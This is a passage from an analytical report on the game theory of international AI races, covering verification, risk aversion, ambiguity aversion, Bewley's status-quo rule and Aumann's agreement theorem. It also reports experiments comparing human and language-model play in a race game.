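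Verification also reduces what a side can gain by cheating, and this matters more for a B that sees little danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models an agreement that collapses into a race once either side detects cheating. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth U, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If r is the risk of catastrophe in a race and q is the cheat's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, a side keeps the agreement when

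U × (1 − r) × q < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk is 10%, a side cheats only if doing so gives it at least a 74% chance of winning. Each side can apply the formula with its own estimate of the risk (this report's own calculation). If A puts the risk at 40%, it never cheats. If B puts it at 1%, it keeps the agreement as long as its chance of winning by cheating is below 67%. Although B sees almost no danger from AI, it prefers what it has to roughly even odds of dominating or being dominated. If winning is worth 2, however, B cheats once its chance of winning reaches about 51%, so even a tiny head start would tempt it.

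The payoffs used throughout this report resemble that second case, since an even chance of 10 or −10 is worth the same as a mutual pause. B therefore needs some fear of catastrophe to keep an agreement, but less when verification is good. Suppose the risk is the same whoever races, and A joins the race once it catches B cheating (again this report's own working). B then keeps the agreement if it puts the risk above

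(2q − 1) / (2q + 9)

If cheating makes B certain to win, the threshold is 9.1%, as before. If A detects the cheating early enough to hold B's chance of winning to 75%, the threshold falls to 4.8%, and at 60% it falls to 2%. Verification could therefore let A reach an agreement with a B that would otherwise have raced, even if B's estimate of the danger stays the same.

The agreement's design affects how much a state can gain by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that if states only monitor each other, they keep large stocks of chips that they could quickly turn to forbidden work, so the agreement's collapse could start a very fast race. Chips that block forbidden work would prevent this, but a state that found a way around the block could gain a much bigger lead, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted. If such a loophole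 gave B a 90% chance of winning, B's threshold would go back up to 7.4%.

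## Different probabilities compared with different attitudes to risk

A state may see little reason to hold back because it thinks catastrophe is unlikely, or because it agrees with its rival about how likely it is but minds it less. State A can therefore be "more afraid" than state B in several ways. It may think catastrophe is more likely. It may have a larger stakes ratio, because it thinks catastrophe would be worse or winning less valuable. Or it may be more risk-averse, meaning less willing to gamble even when it knows the odds.

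### Why a choice doesn't reveal the reason

The condition for preferring a mutual pause to racing alone can be rearranged as

[own risk / (1 − own risk)] × stakes ratio > 1

The term in brackets is the odds of catastrophe, and the choice depends only on its product with the stakes ratio. A side that puts its own risk at 20% and has a stakes ratio of 10 gets a product of 2.5, as does a side that puts the risk at 50% and has a stakes ratio of 2.5. Both prefer the pause, so an observer can't tell from this choice which combination a side has. The rule for joining a rival's race has the same form, with added risk / (1 − rival risk) in the brackets, so an observer can't tell from whether a state joins either.

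New evidence can distinguish different probabilities from different attitudes to risk. Suppose racing alone is either safe or carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, and nobody knows which. The table, calculated for this report, shows two pairs of rivals. A side with a product above 1 would keep to a mutual pause.

| | Belief that racing is dangerous | Stakes ratio | Product now | Product if danger is proved |
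|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, A | 90% | 30 | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| First pair, B | 10% | 30 | 0.15 | 1.58 |
| Second pair, A | 90% | 30 | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| Second pair, B | 90% | 3 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

At first the two pairs behave identically. A is willing to pause and B races. But if conclusive evidence shows that racing is dangerous, the first pair agree to pause, while the second pair remain divided. (Proof that racing is safe would make everyone race.)

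In the first pair, B switches once it is about 65% sure that racing is dangerous, which takes evidence roughly 16 times as likely to appear if racing is dangerous as if it is safe. In the second pair, evidence about the 5% would not make B pause. B would pause only if its stakes ratio were above 19, so A would have to change what B stands to gain or lose. An agreement to share the benefits of AI, for example, could raise the ratio enough, but only if it cut B's gain from winning to less than a sixth of its present value.

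The two versions of B also value research differently. If winning is worth 10 and A is pausing, the first B expects 8.45 from racing now, and 9 if it can first find out whether racing is dangerous, so the research is worth 0.55 to it. The research is worth nothing to the second B, because it would race whatever the result. A government that shows no interest in measuring the danger may therefore already believe the danger is real, or it may just dislike what the research might find.

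### Risk aversion and the stakes ratio

Economists represent risk aversion with a curved utility function, on which each further gain adds less utility than the one before. In *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, Osborne compares two people by assuming that they rank all certain outcomes in the same order, but that the more cautious person's utility is a concave (downward-bending) function of the other's. Bad outcomes therefore count for more relative to good ones. Whenever the less cautious person prefers a certain outcome to a gamble, the more cautious person does too, and the more cautious person also refuses some gambles that the other would accept.

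Suppose B has the usual payoffs of 10 for winning, 0 for a mutual pause, −10 for losing and −100 for catastrophe. A more risk-averse A might value the same outcomes at 10, 0, −12 and −350 (this report's own working). A's stakes ratio is then 35, and it prefers a mutual pause once its own risk is above 2.8%, compared with 9.1% for B. In this choice, being more risk-averse is equivalent to having a larger stakes ratio.

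If the rival is already racing, pausing is also a gamble. When the rival's racing alone carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, B stays out if joining would add more than 8 percentage points to that risk, and A stays out if it would add more than 2.5. But if joining adds no risk, even an extremely risk-averse A joins, because doing so improves its chance of winning.

Calling a government risk-averse is harder than calling it more risk-averse than another. O'Neill argues in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory* that a concave utility function means something only if the goal has an interval scale, like money, where equal steps stand for equal amounts. Most international decisions have no such scale, so O'Neill considers many statements in the field formally meaningless. In an AI race, for example, nobody can measure whether defeat is as far below a mutual pause as victory is above it.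 Comparing A with B avoids this problem because it requires only that they rank the outcomes in the same order.

### How much curvature matters

Consumption does have a scale, and Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses it to work out how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. Utility from consuming c is

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the curvature, death is worth 0, and the constant ū makes life worth more than death. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c. Jones sets ū so that a year of life for an average American is worth six times a year's consumption, whatever the value of γ.

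In the simpler of Jones's two models, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. A society with log utility should run it for 40 years, accepting a total risk of 33% to become 55 times richer. With a utility curvature of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, even a society with log utility shouldn't run the AI at all. Jones made up both annual risks, but comparing them shows how sensitive the answer is to beliefs about the risk as well as to curvature.

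In the second model, society takes a one-time risk when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table gives the largest risk worth taking for each of three possible benefits.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When the curvature is above 1, utility from consumption has a ceiling. At a curvature of 2 or 3, rapid growth already brings society close to that ceiling, so even infinite consumption is worth only a little more. The ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer lives, and they greatly increase the risk worth taking.

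These cutoffs can be converted into stakes ratios (this report's own calculation). If W is the gain from successful AI and |D| is the loss of everything society would have had without it, Jones's cutoff is W / (W + |D|), the same as the threshold for racing alone. In the growth column, the stakes ratio is about 1.9 with a curvature of 1.01, 19 with a curvature of 2 and 52 with a curvature of 3. Two governments that both put the danger at 10% and expect the same growth could therefore disagree about whether to go ahead if their curvatures differ.

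The last column shows that stakes can depend partly on beliefs. With a curvature of 3, the stakes ratio falls from 52 to 2.8 if AI also halves the death rate. Whether AI would do so is a factual question, so a government's stakes ratio may be small because the government is optimistic about medicine, and evidence could change it. Evidence about longevity might therefore sway the second B in the earlier example, even though evidence about catastrophe would not.

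Caring more about the future doesn't reliably make a society more cautious either. With infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, Jones finds that discounting the future less lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if they halve. Jones also expects poorer people to accept more risk for higher living standards, because extra consumption is worth more to them. By the same reasoning, a poorer state might race while a richer one holds back, even if they agree about the danger. But Jones models a society with no rival, so these cutoffs don't settle whether a state should join a race.

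### Risk aversion in contests

In the economics of contests, participants spend money or effort to improve their chance of winning a prize. In *Risk Aversion in Contests*, Skaperdas and Gan (1995) find that the more risk-averse contestant always has the better chance under limited liability, which caps what a contestant can lose. Without that cap, the more risk-averse contestant may or may not have the better chance.

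Risk aversion gives a contestant reasons to spend both less and more. Spending is a gamble, because a loser gets nothing for it, so a risk-averse contestant wants to spend less. But spending also makes defeat less likely, and in that respect it works like insurance, which is a reason to spend more.

The first effect is weaker under limited liability, where a loser ends up with nothing however much it spent. Suppose the prize is 100 and each side's chance of winning is its share of total spending. B values money at face value, while A values it by its square root, which makes A risk-averse. By this report's own working, A spends about 47 in equilibrium and B about 36, so A wins 56% of the time. A spends more because it will give up more of its winnings for a better chance of winning, and any money it saves is no use to it if it loses. A state that expects defeat to cost it everything is in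 a similar position, but one that expects to survive defeat would still have a use for the money it had saved.

In the two-player model in *Contests as Selection Mechanisms*, more risk aversion lowers a player's chance of winning unless that player already has a large enough advantage. When the prize is big enough, a less able but less risk-averse player can do as well as a more able opponent, or better. A laboratory experiment confirmed both predictions.

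None of these contests includes a disaster that ruins everyone. In an AI race, spending on speed may raise the risk of such a disaster, which gives a timid state another reason to spend less. Skaperdas and Gan also find that risk aversion makes no difference if contestants share the prize according to their effort. Sharing the benefits of AI in this way could stop attitudes to winning and losing from affecting the race, but it wouldn't remove a disagreement about catastrophe.

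### Risk aversion in bargaining

If the sides negotiate instead, risk aversion usually hurts the side that has it. The standard prediction is John Nash's bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that a more risk-averse bargainer gets worse terms under this solution when the deals' outcomes are certain. For example, if A and B divide 10 and both value money at face value, each gets 5. If A instead values money by its square root, A gets only 3.3 (this report's own calculation). A gets less because A is more willing to accept a modest, certain share than to hold out for a bigger one and risk a breakdown.

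Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that this result is fragile. How tough a bargainer is depends on its aversion to gambles that could end in a breakdown or a comparably bad deal. One bargainer can be more averse than another to every other kind of gamble and still be tougher against every opponent. So a government's caution about budgets or elections is weak evidence of how it would bargain over AI.

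Risk aversion can even help a player when the deal itself is risky. In Roth and Rothblum (1982), *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, a deal may be a lottery that could leave a player worse off than no deal. The more risk-averse that player is, the better the terms it needs before it will agree.

Suppose A and B have both paused and are considering a joint AI project with a 5% risk of catastrophe (this report's own working). If it succeeds, they divide gains worth 30. If both value catastrophe at −100, Nash's bargaining solution gives each of them 15. If A is more risk-averse and values catastrophe at −350, it needs at least 18.4 to take part. Nash's solution then gives it 21.6, which compensates it for accepting a danger that B minds less.

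How risk aversion affects A's bargaining position depends on what happens without a deal. Here the alternative was a safe pause, so A could refuse the gamble. If the deal is a pause and the alternative is a race, A gambles by refusing, and the same risk aversion makes it more eager to settle. Most proposed AI agreements are of this second kind, so risk aversion would more often weaken A's position than strengthen it.

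Osborne's model treats bargaining as a waiting game in which either side can concede at any moment and delay hurts both. More risk-averse players concede earlier. But when Osborne matches players from two separate groups and makes one group more risk-averse, the other group ends up worse off. Much as in the mixed equilibrium in chicken, a more risk-averse rival keeps waiting only if it thinks the other side is more likely to concede soon, so in equilibrium the other side has to concede faster. Less risk-averse players can even gain by pretending to be more risk-averse than they are. The result depends on players making each other indifferent between waiting and conceding, so it deserves the same suspicion as the reversal in chicken.

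### Experiments with AI races

In an experiment published in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han tested whether people's attitudes to risk predict how they race. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Whoever was further ahead at the end of the race won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. The winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the fraction of the winner's choices that were unsafe.

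The 338 people in the analysis chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Contrary to what the researchers had predicted in advance, people did not play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and their choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play.

Risk aversion had ample opportunity to affect players' choices, according to this report's own calculations for a race of nine rounds, the average length. When the maximum risk is 90%, a player who always plays safe against a rival who never does earns a certain 5.4 points. Always playing unsafe as well earns 6.8 on average, with a 10% chance of 68 and a 90% chance of nothing. A cautious person should take the 5.4. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice is enough to win and carries only a 10% risk of a setback. It raises the average payoff from 59 to about 99,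 which may help explain why unsafe play was so common even at a maximum risk of 90%.

The stakes were small, since 100 points were worth £2. The result is good evidence that a preference for small gambles doesn't carry over to a race for small prizes, but it is much weaker evidence of how a government would weigh the loss of everything.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development, as the paper's title says, is weaker than the evidence that players copy their opponents' unsafe choices. In a regression without interactions, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the opponent had just made one. An exploratory analysis found an effect of falling behind after rounds in which both players had been safe. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis took first-round choices into account and not significant (p = 0.113) when it didn't. After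 players had made an unsafe choice themselves, the estimates suggested that they were more likely to make another if they were further ahead.

The higher rate of unsafe play at 10% risk is also uncertain. The researchers added that condition later, and about 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition. The difference between the risk levels was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

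Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, a simulated population in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more and occasionally switch at random. Some players always play safe, some always play unsafe, and others start with either safe or unsafe and then copy their opponent's last move. When earnings strongly influence which strategies players copy, the most common strategy is to always play unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, to start unsafe and then copy the opponent at 60%, and to start safe and then copy the opponent at 90%.

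That version predicts unsafe play 99% of the time at 10%, 98% at 60% and only 2% at 90%, which is very different from what people did. The model comes closer to the data when earnings have much less influence and random switching is more common. This is a weak test, because the researchers could adjust the model's settings and had only three averages to match.

### People and language models in the same race

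*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compares seven language models' play in the same two-player game with the human data. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People also varied much more than most of the models. A clustering program sorted the sequences of play into eleven patterns, and all eleven occurred among the humans, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

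The comparison confirmed that a person's choice of gamble had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015). Telling a language model to act as a very risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one, however, raised its rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. But an instruction to take risks isn't comparable to a risk preference that someone already has, so the results don't show that risk attitudes matter more to language models than to people.

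It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. They didn't report this test for the seven models in the main comparison, and they describe their findings as exploratory.

Neither study tests players with different beliefs about the danger. Both players in a race knew the same maximum risk, competed for the same prize and endangered only themselves. Comparing pairs who face a 10% risk with pairs who face a 90% risk can't show what happens when a player who believes the risk is 10% races one who believes it is 90%. An experiment could test this by giving two players different evidence about one shared risk, asking each for an estimate, and letting them see each other's answers before they race. Varying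 the prize separately would then show whether people respond the same way to a rival who doubts the danger and a rival who only values winning more.

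## When the probability of catastrophe is itself unknown

Every player in the race experiments knew the maximum risk, but governments do not. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, that forecasts of wider catastrophes such as a permanent loss of control are significantly higher, and that all of them "face significant model uncertainty". A government might therefore be willing to say only that its own risk is between 2% and 30%.

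In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can't. Later theorists, including the statistician Leonard Savage, argued that the distinction shouldn't affect choices, because a rational person who has to bet will act as if they had assigned a probability. Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), described bets in which many people don't act this way.

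One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A person bets on a colour and wins $100 if they draw a ball of that colour. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the first urn whichever colour it is. No probabilities fit these choices, because red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely in the second urn. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain them either, since the prize is always the same.

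Ellsberg relied on informal questioning, but many people, including Savage himself, kept to their choices after Ellsberg showed them that they were breaking Savage's axioms. Ellsberg attributed these choices to what he called ambiguity. He expected it to be high for the results of research and for the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent, both of which are involved in an AI race.

### Three ways to choose without a single probability

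Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) proposed maxmin expected utility, in which a person has a set of probabilities, works out each option's lowest expected payoff over that set, and picks the option for which it is highest. They proved that people choose this way if their preferences satisfy a few conditions. The most distinctive is uncertainty aversion, which means that a mixture of two equally attractive gambles is at least as good as either. In the unknown urn, for example, tossing a coin to choose the colour guarantees a 50% chance of winning.

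With the usual payoffs (again this report's own working), racing alone is worth 10 − 110 × own risk, which is 7.8 at a risk of 2% and −23 at 30%. A mutual pause is worth 0, which is better than the worst case of −23, so a maxmin player pauses. It would also pause for any other range whose top was above 9.1%, however low the bottom was.

A less extreme player gives the worst case a weight w and the best case the rest. It races if

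7.8 × (1 − w) − 23 × w > 0

So the player races unless the worst case gets more than about 25% of the weight. Ellsberg suggested weighing the worst case against a best estimate instead, and giving the estimate more weight the more confident the person is in it. If the best estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 5%, racing is worth 4.5 on that estimate, and the player pauses once the worst case gets more than 16% of the weight.

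Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, avoid singling out the extremes. Their decision-maker rates an option by

E_μ φ(E_π u)

π is one possible set of odds, and E_π u is the option's expected payoff at those odds. μ is the side's belief about how likely each set of odds is to be the true one, and φ is an increasing function. If φ bends downward, low expected payoffs count for more. For example, suppose a side thinks there is an 85% chance that its own risk is 2% and a 15% chance that it is 30%. Its average risk is 6.2% and its expected payoff from racing alone is 3.2, so it races if it considers only the average. If its φ multiplies negative expected payoffs by more than about 1.9 and leaves positive ones unchanged, it pauses.

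In any of these models, two sides with identical evidence can act as if they disagreed about the risk. Suppose A and B both accept that the probability of catastrophe is between 2% and 30%. A gives the worst case half the weight and B gives it a tenth, with the rest going to the best case. A then acts as if the risk were 16% and B as if it were 4.8%, so A would keep to a mutual pause and B would race. An observer would probably conclude that A thinks catastrophe is more than three times as likely as B does. This gap shrinks as the evidence improves, unlike a difference in stakes. If research narrowed the range to between 12% and 20%, both would prefer the pause.

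Klibanoff and colleagues say their model separates ambiguity, which is a matter of beliefs, from a person's attitude to it. Epstein (2010), in *Three Paradoxes for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, uses an Ellsberg-style thought experiment to argue that this separation is doubtful. If Epstein is right, it may be impossible to say how much of A's caution comes from A's beliefs and how much from A's attitude to ambiguity.

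### What the doubt is about

Ambiguity aversion sounds like a reason for caution, but against a rival that is already racing, its effect depends on which probability is unknown.

Suppose A is sure that the rival risk is 20% but unsure how much its own entry would add. Its best estimate is 5 percentage points, but the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 20. On the best estimate, A expects −25 from joining and −28 from staying out, so it joins. In the worst case, where entry adds 20 points, joining is worth −40. If A uses Ellsberg's rule, its doubt about the added risk makes it stay out once the worst case gets more than 20% of the weight.

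Suppose instead that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, that each side is equally likely to win, and that A is sure its own AI carries a 30% risk. A knows only that the risk from B's AI is between 5% and 40%, with 10% as its best estimate. On that estimate, A expects −21 from racing and −19 from staying out, so it stays out. If B's risk is 40%, A expects −34.5 from racing and −46 from staying out. A therefore races if it gives this worst case more than about 15% of the weight and its best estimate the rest. Doubt about B's safety then has the same effect as the saviour premium, even though A's best estimate is that B's AI is safer.

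A third possibility is that A and B face the same unknown risk, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. A maxmin state compares leading and following at the lowest chance of control it considers possible, because both options have their lowest payoffs there. If the state thinks the chance of control is between 40% and 80%, and the winner takes everything, it waits until the AI is worth 2.5 times the investment, as it would if it were certain the chance was 40%. Doubt about the size of the catastrophe still makes no difference.

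A real government probably has all of these doubts at once, so knowing that it dislikes ambiguity isn't enough to predict whether it will race.

Cabrales, Braas and colleagues, in *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, studied a game in which a group succeeds only if its members contribute enough in total, and both the chance of success and the effort required are uncertain. People with maxmin preferences should contribute more when the probabilities are unknown, but among 1,500 people representative of the Spanish population, ambiguity had no effect on average.

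### Doubt about what the rival will do

A side may also be unsure how its rival will act, even if it has a good idea of what to expect. Dow and Werlang (1994), in *Nash Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, extend equilibrium to players like this and show that one exists however averse to uncertainty they are. Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2005), in *Ambiguity and Social Interaction*, use a version that also allows optimism. Each player expects the rival to choose a best response, but doesn't fully trust that expectation. It values its own choice at

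λ × best payoff + γ × worst payoff + (1 − λ − γ) × expected payoff

where λ measures its optimism, γ its pessimism, and the best and worst payoffs are those the rival's choice could produce.

In one of their examples, a firm is deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. It would make a profit if the monopolist shared the market and a loss in a price war. The firm expects the monopolist to share, but if the loss would be twice the profit, it still stays out unless it gives sharing more than two thirds of the weight.

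Pessimism has opposite effects in an AI race modeled as chicken and one modeled as a stag hunt. The table shows these effects for a side that expects its rival to pause and has no optimism.

| Game | Own, rival and joint risk | Choice if it trusts its expectation | Pessimism needed to reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 20%, 20%, 20% | Pause | 60% |
| Stag hunt | 10%, 10%, 10% | Pause | 10% |
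| Chicken | 5%, 5%, 20% | Race | 45% |

In the stag hunt, a pessimistic side races for fear that its rival will. If either side is pessimistic enough, both race. Eichberger and colleagues find the same in a model of peace-making, where each party gets the full benefit of its effort only if the other also makes an effort. The only equilibrium is for neither to try if the parties are pessimistic enough, and peace if they are optimistic enough.

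In a game of chicken, a pessimistic side pauses because it fears that both sides will race. If only A is pessimistic, A pauses and B races. If both are pessimistic, both pause, which isn't a Nash equilibrium of the ordinary game. Mutual doubt could therefore lead to restraint without an agreement, although each side would race if it became confident that the other would pause. Greater transparency would make this restraint less stable, whereas it would help sustain restraint in a stag hunt.

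Experiments support the stag hunt prediction better than the one for chicken. *Strategic Ambiguity and Decision-making* (Kelsey and le Roux, 2016) reports on games played by 181 students in Britain and India. In some games, as in a stag hunt, more effort by one player made effort more worthwhile for the other, while in others, as in chicken, it made effort less worthwhile. When players faced someone from their own country, 63% and 73% of those in one role chose the option that was safest against ambiguity in the two stag hunt-type games, compared with 50% and 67% in the two chicken-type games. Many of the same students accepted an ambiguous bet on balls drawn from an urn, so people's attitude to unknown odds may be a poor guide to how they treat an unpredictable rival.

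Players were not more cautious overall against a foreign opponent, contrary to what Kelsey and le Roux had expected. But an earlier experiment by Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2006) found that the type of opponent mattered. If the subjects were averse to ambiguity, their choices implied that they found a grandmother harder to predict than a game theorist.

*Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* (Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues, 2022) compared how much guaranteed money people would accept instead of playing a game with how much they would accept instead of a lottery with the same prizes. Most people were pessimistic about getting the outcome they wanted in a stag hunt, but optimistic in a market-entry game, which resembles chicken because each player wants to enter only if the other stays out. Both attitudes favour racing in an AI race, because a pessimist in a stag hunt expects the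 rival to defect and an optimist in chicken expects the rival to back down. With the chicken payoffs above, a side that expects its rival to race would race anyway if its optimism were above 55%.

### Bewley's rule and the status quo

The rules so far always produce a choice. In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), Bewley allows for options that a person cannot compare. One option is better than another only if it has a higher expected payoff under every probability the person considers possible. When neither is better, the person stays with the status quo.

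Suppose a side's own risk lies between 2% and 30% and its rival would pause. Racing is better if the risk is below 9.1%, and pausing is better if it is above. The side keeps doing what it has been doing until it can rule out every risk at which that is the better choice. So A and B could have the same evidence, payoffs and attitude and still act differently, because one was already racing and the other was already pausing.

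It is unclear whether racing or pausing is the status quo in AI. Racing looks like the status quo because companies already train more capable models every year, and a pause would need new laws, inspections and broken contracts. But pausing could also count as the status quo, because it would leave the world much as it is, while racing leads to machines unlike any that have existed. Ellsberg thought that ambiguity favours familiar activities because their risks seem well understood, and added that this confidence may be "self-deceptive, based on ignoring some treacherous possibilities". That seems to describe the AI industry, which continues to scale up because the previous model did no great harm.

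The status quo can also change. Suppose B is already racing and, under Bewley's rule, refuses to pause because it can't rule out that the risk is low. If a crisis or a temporary agreement stopped both sides for a while, pausing might become B's new status quo. B would then need to rule out that the risk was high before it resumed, so the same doubt that had kept it from pausing would help to sustain the pause.

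### Objections and replies

Ellsberg anticipated the objection that such rules count the worst possibilities twice, since a person's best estimate already includes them, weighted by how likely they are. He replied that when people have little faith in an estimate and the stakes are high, it is sensible to prefer options that would do tolerably well if the estimate were wrong. He didn't claim that this settled the matter, and wrote that discussions with Thomas Schelling had given him doubts.

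A more practical objection is that the answer depends heavily on which probabilities go into the set. A maxmin player races alone if the range runs from 2% to 9%, but pauses if it extends to 10%. Weighting the best and worst cases makes the change less abrupt but doesn't remove the problem. If the top of the range rises from 30% to 60%, a side pauses once it puts 12% of the weight on the worst case, rather than 25%. An official who wanted a particular decision could get it by arguing about the most extreme estimate worth considering.

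In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, a person's choices uniquely determine the set of probabilities, so the set need not include every probability that anyone has proposed. This answers the objection if the aim is to describe how a government behaves, but it doesn't tell an adviser which probabilities to include. In the smooth model, an extreme estimate matters less the less likely it is to be right, but somebody has to judge that likelihood, which may be as hard as choosing a single probability of catastrophe.

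These rules can also make people abandon their plans, which economists call dynamic inconsistency. Another of Ellsberg's urns shows how (the sequence of steps is this report's own). It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player wins if the ball drawn is yellow, and must choose before the draw whether red or black will also win. Choosing black guarantees a two-thirds chance of winning, while choosing red guarantees only one third, so a maxmin player plans to choose black. After the draw, the player is told that the ball isn't yellow. Red now has at least a one-third chance, but black may have none, because all 60 unknown balls could be yellow. The player now wants to switch to red, even though they knew from the start that they might hear this news.

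A state that reasons this way could agree in advance how it would respond to a safety test, then want to break the agreement when the result arrived. Its rival would have reason to distrust it even if it had agreed sincerely. One reply is that such a state can foresee its change of mind and either bind itself or choose only plans it will carry out. A government that answers to voters or to a new leader may find it difficult to bind itself.

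Another reply is to allow only sets of probabilities for which the problem can't arise. Hellmann and Thijssen (2015), in *Ambiguity in a Real Option Game*, do this in a model of two investors who each want to move first, one of whom is a maxmin player. They assume a "strongly rectangular" set, which roughly means that any possible odds for one stage can go with any possible odds for the next. In the urn, a rectangular set would have to combine the possibility that no balls are yellow with the possibility that every ball that isn't yellow is red. Together these imply that every ball is red, although the player knows that only 30 are. With that case included, the player prefers red from the start and no longer changes its mind, but it also loses the preference for known odds that Ellsberg set out to explain.

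## Whether rational rivals can share their evidence and still disagree

A government that distrusts its own estimate of the danger could consult its rival's. In the examples so far, A and B haven't treated each other's estimates as evidence about AI. Many game theorists would call this irrational, because each side may know something the other doesn't. Whether it is irrational depends on why the two sides disagree.

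### One lottery behind every belief

When two players, A and B, don't know each other's payoffs, A's choice depends on what it thinks B's payoffs are, on what it thinks B thinks A's payoffs are, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this regress by starting the game with a lottery that gives each player a type, which covers its payoffs and its information. Each player sees only its own type, but everyone knows the odds of the lottery.

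Suppose both sides put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, whoever races, and each is one of two types (this report's own working, with the usual payoffs). A grave type counts catastrophe as −100 and a mild type counts it as −20. The lottery has these odds:

| | B is grave | B is mild |
|---|---|---|
| **A is grave** | 40% | 10% |
| **A is mild** | 10% | 40% |

If A is grave, it infers that B is 80% likely to be grave too. It also knows that a grave B would infer the same about A, so this one table determines everything each side believes about the other's beliefs. Mild types race whatever happens. Grave types are in a stag hunt and pause if they are at least 40% sure that their rival will. Their 80% belief exceeds that threshold, so there is an equilibrium in which grave types pause and mild types race.

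Types can also differ in what they know about the danger. If all their beliefs come from the same lottery, two players can assign different probabilities to catastrophe only if they have seen different evidence. Economists call this the Harsanyi doctrine, though Harsanyi was less strict. In Part III of the same work, published in 1968, he recommended assuming a common prior unless there is a special reason not to, and extended the theory to games without a common prior.

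### Why announced estimates have to meet

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people with a common prior can't "agree to disagree". If both update by Bayes' rule, and their estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal.

A small example shows how this happens (the table is this report's own). There are ten equally likely states of the world, and two of them end in catastrophe. A has run a safety test that may have raised an alarm. B knows which of two training methods the developers will use. Both know how the ten states divide up:

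| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 3 states, 1 catastrophe | 1 state, 1 catastrophe |
| **No alarm** | 2 states, 0 catastrophes | 4 states, 0 catastrophes |

In fact, the test raised an alarm and the method is X. The two sides take turns announcing their estimates, without revealing what they have seen.

1. B says 20%, because one of the five states with method X ends in catastrophe. A learns nothing, since B would also have said 20% with method Y.
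2. A says 50%, because two of the four states with an alarm end in catastrophe. Without an alarm A would have said 0%, so B now knows about the alarm.
3. B says 33%. With method Y it would have said 100%, so A now knows that the method is X.
4. A says 33%, and neither has any reason to move again.

The general proof starts with all the states that remain possible given what is common knowledge. If A's estimate is common knowledge, A would give the same estimate in every one of those states, whatever it had privately seen. The probability of catastrophe across all the states, calculated from the shared prior, is an average of the estimates A would give in them, so it must equal A's estimate. B's estimate must equal the same probability, because the states and the prior are the same for both.

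In the example, B would say 20% in all ten states at the start, while A would say 50% in four of them and 0% in the other six, which also averages 20%. A and B can disagree at 50% and 20% only while B doesn't know which number A will announce.

Two sides can agree without having learned everything they could from each other. Suppose each has privately tossed a coin, and catastrophe happens if and only if the coins match. Both put the risk at 50% and stop there, although they would know for certain whether catastrophe will happen if they compared coins.

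The theorem also requires each side to know that they share a prior, because otherwise A could attribute B's low estimate to an odd prior. Each must also believe that the other reasons correctly and reports honestly, though rival governments have obvious reasons to misstate their estimates. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the obstacles to sharing data can also make it hard to establish each side's honest estimate as common knowledge.

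If the premises hold, A wouldn't need to see B's secret test results, since B's estimate would be enough. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson's *Are Disagreements Honest?*, quoted in Econlib (2015), describes another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

### The dispute over common priors

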